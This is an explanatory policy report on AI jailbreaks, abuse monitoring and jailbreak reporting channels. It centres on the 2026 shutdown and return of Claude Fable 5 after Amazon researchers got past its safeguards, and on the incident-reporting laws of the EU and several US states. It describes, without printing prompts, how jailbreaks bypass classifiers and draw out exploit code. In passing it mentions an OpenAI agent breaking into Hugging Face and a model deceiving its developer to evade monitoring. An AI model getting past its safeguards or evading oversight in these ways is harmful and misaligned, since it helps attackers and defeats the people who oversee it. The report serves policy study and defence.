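# Public reporting channels and dedicated jailbreak monitoring as conditions on AI developers: what they cover and what they miss

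## Jailbreaks, abuse monitoring and reporting channels explained

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output the developer meant to block. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (the GPT models) and other leading developers try to prevent jailbreaks, but none has ruled them out, so they need ways to learn about the ones that succeed. A developer can monitor how people use its model, and it can give outsiders an address for reporting jailbreaks and read the reports. Both practices became a matter of public policy in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline over a reported jailbreak. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the model's return, Anthropic promised a team to monitor its "key jailbreak submission channels" around the clock.

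### Why models refuse some requests

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such help. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the stock example of a user who asks how to make a bomb.

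Most requests near the line are harder to judge than that one, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups by risk. Ransomware and other malware are prohibited for everyone. Hired security testers and criminals both write working exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to break in, so Fable 5 blocks requests for them until Anthropic can better tell the two groups apart. Fable 5 sometimes allows requests to find flaws that other tools can already find. It should always allow debugging, but its safeguards sometimes block it.

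Besides training models to refuse, developers add safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. OpenAI runs two in sequence, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety document for that family of models. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics, and a slower model then reads those and decides what to block. On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. The real miss rate may be lower because ordinary traffic is easier than the test set, but the system still missed about a fifth of the hard cyber cases, which is a lot to leave to other safeguards.

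A developer can catch more harmful requests by making the classifier stricter, but this also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this zone a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few. Testers use different thresholds for "universal". In a contest that Anthropic ran on an early set of classifiers, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten questions on a forbidden list. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), requires success on more than three quarters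 of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. A technique that worked on eight questions out of ten would therefore be universal by FAR.AI's definition but not by Anthropic's. A developer's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret unless the developer also states its threshold.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI explains that a serious cyberattack with a model's help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would need far more effort and the quality of the work would fall. A universal jailbreak avoids this because the same technique works on every exchange.

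The argument works well for long tasks but is weaker when a single answer gives an attacker the missing piece. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, warn that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk subjects are still dangerous. Anthropic's draft severity scale also allows for this by letting assessors raise the rating of a narrow technique if, for example, it uncovers a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

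### Why developers say full resistance is probably impossible

Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI calls them "endemic". Both companies have an interest in saying so, since it lowers the standard that others can hold them to. But the claim also has a technical basis, because a model or classifier learns what to answer and what to refuse from a finite set of examples. As CNAS explains, better examples make these decisions more accurate, but no system generalizes perfectly from them, so some harmful prompts will always be treated as acceptable.

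That reasoning shows that errors exist, but the effort an attacker needs to find one has to be measured, and it depends heavily on who is looking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours. It could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live feedback from the classifiers, which no ordinary attacker can. Without that help, FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques and found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the family.

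Resistance to jailbreaks also improves from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can try repeatedly may still find the 8.5% it doesn't refuse useful.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and relies on monitoring to detect and shut down those that succeed. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, and it makes handling successful jailbreaks part of the safeguard.

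### The life of a jailbreak

In a standard description of how software flaws are handled, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Jailbreaks go through much the same phases, but the person who finds one may also use it before reporting it, or instead of reporting it. Deployment can also come before public awareness, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can itself install a fix for every user.

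| Stage | What happens | Tools that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds a technique that works | Bug bounties, hired testers |
| Use | Someone obtains blocked output with it | Safety classifiers, abuse monitoring |
| Report | The finder tells the developer or an authority | Reporting channels, submission monitoring |
| Triage | Staff check the report and decide how fast to act | Severity scores |
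| Fix and test | Engineers change the safeguards and repeat the attack | Retesting, false-positive checks |
| Deployment | The fix reaches users | Repeat tests on later models |
| Publication | The finder or developer describes the flaw | Coordinated disclosure |

Many jailbreaks end up on social media, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), partly because even experienced researchers struggle to find reporting channels. Finders may sell others on the black market. A report that reaches the right company may still get no substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, gives for model problems. He attached redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and by his account he received only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling him, but a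 finder in that position has no way of knowing.

If somebody reads the report, the next step is triage, which means checking the report, judging how serious it is and deciding how fast to act. Staff have to reproduce the jailbreak, and developers told Longpre and colleagues that this requires knowing the model, its version, the user's location and the route of access. The route matters because the same model may be available through a website, a programming interface and another company's product. Anthropic's bounty for ordinary software flaws likewise pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the flaw. Staff then rank the jailbreak, perhaps with a severity score. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes one that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released in draft for comment.

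Engineers usually fix a jailbreak by retraining a classifier or the model, then repeat the attack to see whether it still works. OpenAI published results for one universal jailbreak that its own automated search had found. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, compared with 83.6% normally, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With the safeguards of the time switched on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further changes it succeeded on none.

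The zero applies only to that attack. OpenAI also worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. Fixes can also have side effects. The classifier that Anthropic trained against the technique reported in June 2026 flags more harmless coding requests than its predecessor.

Even after a developer deploys a fix, a later model might be vulnerable to the same jailbreak. OpenAI runs regression tests, which repeat old attacks on a new model, and says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it used them on GPT-6 Astra. One company's fix also doesn't protect its competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum has an arrangement for its six member firms to share information about threats, but a developer outside that group may hear of a technique only when it becomes public.

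### Two activities called monitoring

Abuse monitoring means watching what users do with a model, in real time or afterwards, to find misuse and act against the accounts responsible. At OpenAI, an account that passes a set risk threshold may get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can then tighten the blocks on that account, restrict its access or ban it. Reviewing past conversations requires keeping them, so Anthropic retains Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy it admits causes real problems with customers.

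Submission monitoring means staffing the inboxes and forms where outsiders report jailbreaks, so that someone reads the reports quickly. Anthropic's promise of round-the-clock monitoring is of this kind. It concerns how soon a person reads a report and does not increase surveillance of users, although the phrase "24/7 monitoring" could suggest otherwise.

Abuse monitoring and submission monitoring miss different things. Abuse monitoring can catch a criminal who would never write to the developer, provided the system recognizes the misuse. A technique disguised well enough to get past a classifier may also get past the monitor, though patterns across many conversations can reveal misuse that is hidden in a single exchange. Submission monitoring covers only what people choose to send, but a good report explains how a technique works and may describe one that abuse monitoring has never recognized.

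Some jailbreaks circulate among people who don't report them and haven't yet used them on the developer's service. Anthropic said in a May 2025 report that it pays outside firms to look for these jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

### Bug bounties, coordinated disclosure, flaws and incidents

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for flaws they find and report under set rules. Anthropic runs one for jailbreaks of its classifiers. Researchers apply to join, and the company pays them on a sliding scale according to an internal grading rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic pays nothing for reports to its newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. This makes it a reporting channel rather than a bounty, although it runs on HackerOne, a platform best known for bounties.

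Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately, allowing a limited time for a fix, and then publishing. In software, the private period has typically lasted a few months, and CERT/CC has brokered such arrangements since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. A bounty can conflict with this practice if its contract forbids the finder from publishing even after the fix.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. By this definition, every working jailbreak is a flaw, even if no one has used it to cause harm.

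An incident is an event in which harm or a breach has occurred, but the CNAS brief uses "jailbreak incident" more loosely, applying it even to the discovery of a technique. Under the stricter definition, a duty to report only incidents can leave out a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has yet used.

### Three strengths of condition

A condition is a term attached to releasing or operating a model. The strongest kind is a legal duty, which binds every company within a law's scope, and companies that ignore it can be penalized. An example is Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems.

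A government term applies to a particular company or model. The Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic in June 2026. Just Security infers that the department probably acted under an export-control statute that lets it privately tell a firm that the firm needs a licence. When the department withdrew the restriction, its letter cited commitments by Anthropic, which according to Cyber Security News (2026) include detecting and reporting security risks and disclosing malicious activity that involves the models. Such a term has force because the department can presumably reimpose a control it has lifted. Outsiders may find the term hard to check because the government did not publish the original order.

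A pledge is a company's own public promise, which the company can withdraw if it accepts some embarrassment. Cooperation under the executive order of 2 June 2026 is close to a pledge, even though a government designed the scheme, because taking part is voluntary (Mayer Brown, 2026).

The same practice can be both a company's own pledge and part of its agreement with the government. Anthropic pledged a round-the-clock team in its own announcement. Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* quotes the Commerce letter as saying that Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". This could mean monitoring users, reading reports, or both.

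### The kinds of evidence

There is little direct evidence that reporting channels reduce harmful outputs. Longpre and colleagues built a tool for sending one report to many recipients, but they leave it to future research to measure whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up triage. Several kinds of evidence are available, and each supports part of the claim.

Legal texts specify what a developer must report, to whom and how soon, but they don't show whether developers comply. Surveys of reporting channels show which jailbreaks people could report today and which no channel would accept, but they cannot count the reports that people gave up on. Theoretical work on severity scores and response times can identify when a faster reply would help, provided its assumptions hold.

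Experiments come closer to measuring the outcome. Researchers can test whether a fix stops the reported technique and close variants, and how many harmless requests it blocks, but only under laboratory conditions. Paid contests and independent tests indicate what skilled people find when invited to look, which may differ from what criminals find. Only observation of deployed systems provides evidence of actual misuse, and it covers only the misuse that monitors noticed. There are decades of data from software disclosure on whether reporting leads to fixes, but their relevance to AI depends on how closely jailbreaks resemble software bugs.

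## The terms on which Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public. Mythos 5 had far fewer safeguards, so it was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. By Friday night both models were offline for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic made commitments to the US government and a longer list of public promises.

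### From release to shutdown

In the days after the release, researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a way to prompt it that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified a number of software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about an unrelated topic. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

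Accounts of the Friday differ more sharply. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official claimed that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, allowed 90 minutes to take both models down, and gave no details of the threat.

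At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, in the US or abroad, use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut everyone out, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

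### How serious the jailbreak was

Officials objected both to the jailbreak and to the way Anthropic handled it. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". Another official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats, because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same gap in another product's, because the model behind them is more dangerous. Officials also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Semafor, which reported the suspicion, could not establish what evidence supported it. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their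 conversations.

The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, rather than "dismissing" it "as isolated". Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow and far less risky than a broad jailbreak. So Anthropic had assessed the report and rated it low, but officials rejected that rating.

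Anthropic later published tests to support its rating. Many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws Fable 5 had found. All eight models it tried on the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On 12 June, the company had already described the flaws as few, minor and previously known.

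Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and created Microsoft's bug bounty, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request before the government imposed the controls, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the paper. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Moussouris also predicted that any attempted fix would only weaken the model for defence, according to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*. The extra false positives from Anthropic's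 new classifier partly support her prediction.

The comparison with weaker models is a good way to judge how much an attacker gained from this particular jailbreak. If other available models would do the same work, the gain was small. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, though the experts who signed the letter made the same comparison. The tests don't show whether a variant of the technique could have drawn more dangerous help out of Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own technical staff thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to its order.

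The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on severity more than the government's. The government has published neither the NSA's assessment nor whatever lay behind the suspicion about China, which would be its best evidence. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic responded responsibly, because that depends on private phone calls that the participants describe differently.

### The return in two steps

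Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by the Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to organizations named in an annex, and to let their foreign employees and its own use it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the models. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the models, since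 the government could vet a short list of organizations but not the public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. His letter that day recorded three commitments by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from a copy that Reuters saw:

- to proactively detect and address security risks;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
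- to report any malicious activity to the government.

Reports differ on whether Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would "deter" or "detect" security risks. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* quotes him as writing "deter", while ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* has "detect", citing the BBC. The difference matters because this verb is the only textual basis for a monitoring duty. A duty to detect risks implies looking for them, whereas a company could deter attackers with better safeguards alone. Most accounts have "detect", which is probably the right reading.

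Lutnick also reserved the power to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic could therefore keep every commitment and still lose its licence-free status if circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter has no criteria for reimposing controls and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

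The threat also depends on a contested legal power. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June order was "on very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick relied on authorities not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours. A company facing criminal penalties and an upcoming public listing may comply just as readily when the legal claim is weak.

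### What the government required and what Anthropic volunteered

Anthropic published its own announcement on the day the controls ended. It is far more specific than the reported parts of the letter, and the two only partly overlap.

| Item | Commerce letter, as reported | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and addressing security risks | Yes, in general terms | Yes, with specific measures |
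| Protocols for future models | Yes | Yes, including early government access for testing |
| Telling the government about malicious activity | Yes | Yes, as "misuse patterns" and early copies of threat reports |
| Telling the government about significant jailbreaks | Not reported | Yes |
| New safety classifier | Not reported | Yes, already built |
| Team monitoring key jailbreak submission channels 24/7 | Not reported | Yes |
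| HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks | Not reported | Yes |
| Right to reimpose controls | Yes | Not mentioned |

As far as outsiders can tell, the round-the-clock team and the public reporting channel are therefore Anthropic's own pledges. Neither appears in the accounts of the letter based on Reuters or Bloomberg, or in Spencer Fane's legal analysis, which separates the letter's three commitments from what Anthropic announced. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also attributes both measures to the company. Commerce might count them towards the promise to detect and address risks, or they might be among the details that neither side has disclosed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The new classifier most likely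 did, because Ghaffary and Eastland describe the officials' main concern as people getting around the models' guardrails.

Anthropic said it was "creating" the team but gave no start date, staffing level, maximum reply time or list of the channels that count as key. It also promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are actively using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed how severe the jailbreak is. A team that works at night and on weekends should speed up that confirmation, but the announcement sets no deadline for it that outsiders could hold the company to.

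The promise to notify the government has a similar gap, because it covers only "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns" and Anthropic decides which ones are significant. When Anthropic identifies one, it will quickly investigate and triage it and notify the appropriate officials. It will also share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them, and take part in a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June executive order set up.

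Read literally, neither notification term would have obliged Anthropic to tell officials about Amazon's finding, the report that started the crisis. The letter commits Anthropic to report malicious activity, and Amazon's researchers were not acting maliciously. Anthropic's own pledge covers only jailbreaks the company judges significant, and in June it judged that this one was not. In practice, Anthropic would now be foolish not to report such a finding, since it knows what can happen when officials hear about one from somebody else.

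### How the decisive report reached officials

The report that led to Fable 5 going offline came from the chief executive of a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, rather than through a public tip line. He was already on the phone to the White House and could speak to the treasury secretary the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. An independent researcher with the same finding would not have had this access, and might have got no further than Barton-Cooper did with SpaceXAI.

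The HackerOne programme gives such people a better route to Anthropic, though not to the government. It is less clear that either of Anthropic's new channel measures would have changed what happened in June. No official has complained that the company was slow to read incoming reports. Kahn notes that nobody has established when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so some delay is possible, but in every account of the dispute the two sides disagreed about what the report meant. The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others addresses that disagreement more directly than overnight monitoring does.

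Bad relations between Anthropic and the government made the situation worse. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the two failed to agree on a contract. Officials were also unhappy that the company had approved about 50 more organizations for access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms firm they suspected of ties to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The choice of reviewer also caused trouble, and Kahn writes that an unnamed source told Axios the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

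This history limits what the case can show. It shows that a single jailbreak report can lead to the shutdown of a widely used model in about a day, and to a new safeguard within three weeks. It doesn't show whether the same report about a company on better terms with the White House would have had the same effect, or how often reports from people without Jassy's contacts lead to anything. It also provides no measure of harmful use before and after the new channels opened, which would be needed to show that they reduce harm.

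The shutdown may also have changed the incentives for future reports. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, according to Nolan. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, but it rates the jailbreaks itself, and those officials can take its products offline. It therefore has a reason to rate a borderline finding as insignificant. A rival has the opposite incentive, because reporting a jailbreak to the government might now remove a competitor's model from the market. There is no evidence that either company has acted on these incentives, but the reporting scheme leaves both risks in place.

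### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a different kind of review at the same time. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) puts the number at roughly 20 and says the government approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more mildly that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government and was limiting the release at the government's request. It adds that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend networks.

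OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July, after CAISI had tested the model and the company had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios described the decision as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", since the executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing and leaves the timing of releases to companies. But the administration had required a licence for Anthropic's models ten days after that order, and an official had told Axios in June that anything at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the government.

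The government restricted GPT-5.6 before its public release, and no outside jailbreak report prompted the restriction. The published accounts mention no terms on reporting channels or monitoring. OpenAI described its own rapid process for reproducing, assessing and fixing newly found jailbreaks and adding them to its tests, but like Anthropic it set no deadlines. Both developers completed government reviews within the same few weeks, but only Anthropic is known to have made commitments about detecting and reporting problems, so the terms look more like the result of two separate negotiations than a standard.

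### The framework that the White House kept private

The June executive order gave officials 60 days to develop a voluntary framework under which companies would offer their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. Officials finished on time and presented the framework on 4 August at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on the day of the meeting that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to The Next Web, the government has classified the benchmarks and the thresholds for deciding which models count, while the framework itself is unclassified but still private.

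Officials did not let those at the meeting scan or photograph the document, so even the companies are largely working from memory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the framework also reports that the final version had no process for public incident reporting, a gap that drew attention after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The framework was the obvious place to turn Anthropic's promises into rules for everyone. In June, Anthropic had asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all leading developers.

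Keeping parts of the framework secret is reasonable for test questions and capability thresholds, but not for a reporting process, which people can't use unless they know it exists. In support of secrecy, Semafor's columnist argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, including offensive cyber capabilities that it would want to keep private anyway. He also thinks critics overestimate how much there is to hide, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

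Critics outside the large companies have pressed for the review framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from both left and right asked for the text in September, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The White House had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared that month. By then OpenAI had submitted its newer Astra model for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or confirm that a review took place.

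CBS News did not report any finding on whether Anthropic had kept its June commitments, or any move to enforce them or extend them to other developers. Anthropic's public pledges are easier to check, because a researcher can at least send a report to the HackerOne programme and time the reply. The three commitments in Lutnick's letter carry more force, but only Anthropic and the government know in detail what they require.

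## Legal texts: what reporting duties require

The EU, California, New York and China all require AI developers to report certain events to an authority. Most of these rules cover events in which somebody has already been harmed, so a developer often does not have to report a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has misused yet. In China, the duty to report depends instead on what the model produces.

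### Who must report, and how soon

In the EU, the AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response. The details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies can follow the Code or show another way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, seeking access to a model or having it recalled.

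California enacted *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that December and, on 27 March 2026, amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both state laws cover "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public on the mainland.

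| Rules | Who must report | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Companies that sign it | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
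| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public services | The "relevant departments in charge" | No fixed limit |

The Code gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It allows 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for breaches of fundamental-rights law. Disruptions and cybersecurity breaches probably have shorter deadlines than deaths because regulators can still limit them while they are going on. After the first report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

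None of these time limits starts when an outsider's warning arrives. The Code's limits start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and California's start when the developer discovers the incident. A company that is slow to read warnings may therefore get a later deadline, which is one legal reason to care about submission monitoring. New York's wording is a little tighter. Under *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the RAISE Act's section on incidents, the 72 hours also start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it can't postpone the deadline by leaving an investigation unfinished.

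The penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report incidents, but these clauses set no fine for failing to report. In China, the authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious.

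### What counts as an incident

According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. A jailbreak that leads to none of these is not a serious incident under this definition.

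If a jailbreak contributes to such harm, the company has to explain how. The Code asks for a root cause analysis, including the inputs used and any "failures or circumventions" of the safeguards. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If it doesn't, companies will have a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

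California and New York set a much higher threshold. Both define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

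Only the last of these requires no harm, and it doesn't fit a jailbreak, because a user can get around the safeguards without the model deceiving its developer.

To be reportable under the two state laws, most harm from jailbreaks would have to qualify as a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to make a poison and killed ten people, the developer might, on a literal reading, have no duty to report it to either state. But a lawyer could argue that the risk had materialized even though fewer people died than feared. Under the EU Code, a single death is enough to require a report.

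Both states also require a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because this rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, it might not oblige a developer to report a user it noticed preparing an attack, though the developer would presumably call the police anyway.

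New York's legislature originally passed a broader duty. Its June 2025 bill would have required developers to report any "safety incident" within 72 hours. Willkie (2025) summarizes a safety incident as either a known case of critical harm or an event that gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of it. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate lists events that could provide such evidence, including the critical failure of technical controls and unauthorized use of a model. A jailbreak that produced real help with weapons would plausibly have met that definition.

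According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act uses California's definitions instead. The final version also dropped independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but kept the 72-hour deadline. New York therefore has a shorter deadline than California for reporting the same small set of events.

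Hochul's concern about specificity had merit, because developers themselves say that no model fully resists jailbreaks, and a duty to report every one would overwhelm a small state office with trivial cases. But the broader bill covered only events that provided demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, so a jailbreak that only made a model swear would not have qualified. Lawmakers could have made that test more precise without requiring that someone be hurt first. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a reporting hub that would similarly accept reports of "hazards" as well as incidents, including dangerous capabilities related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

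### Who else may report, and who must answer

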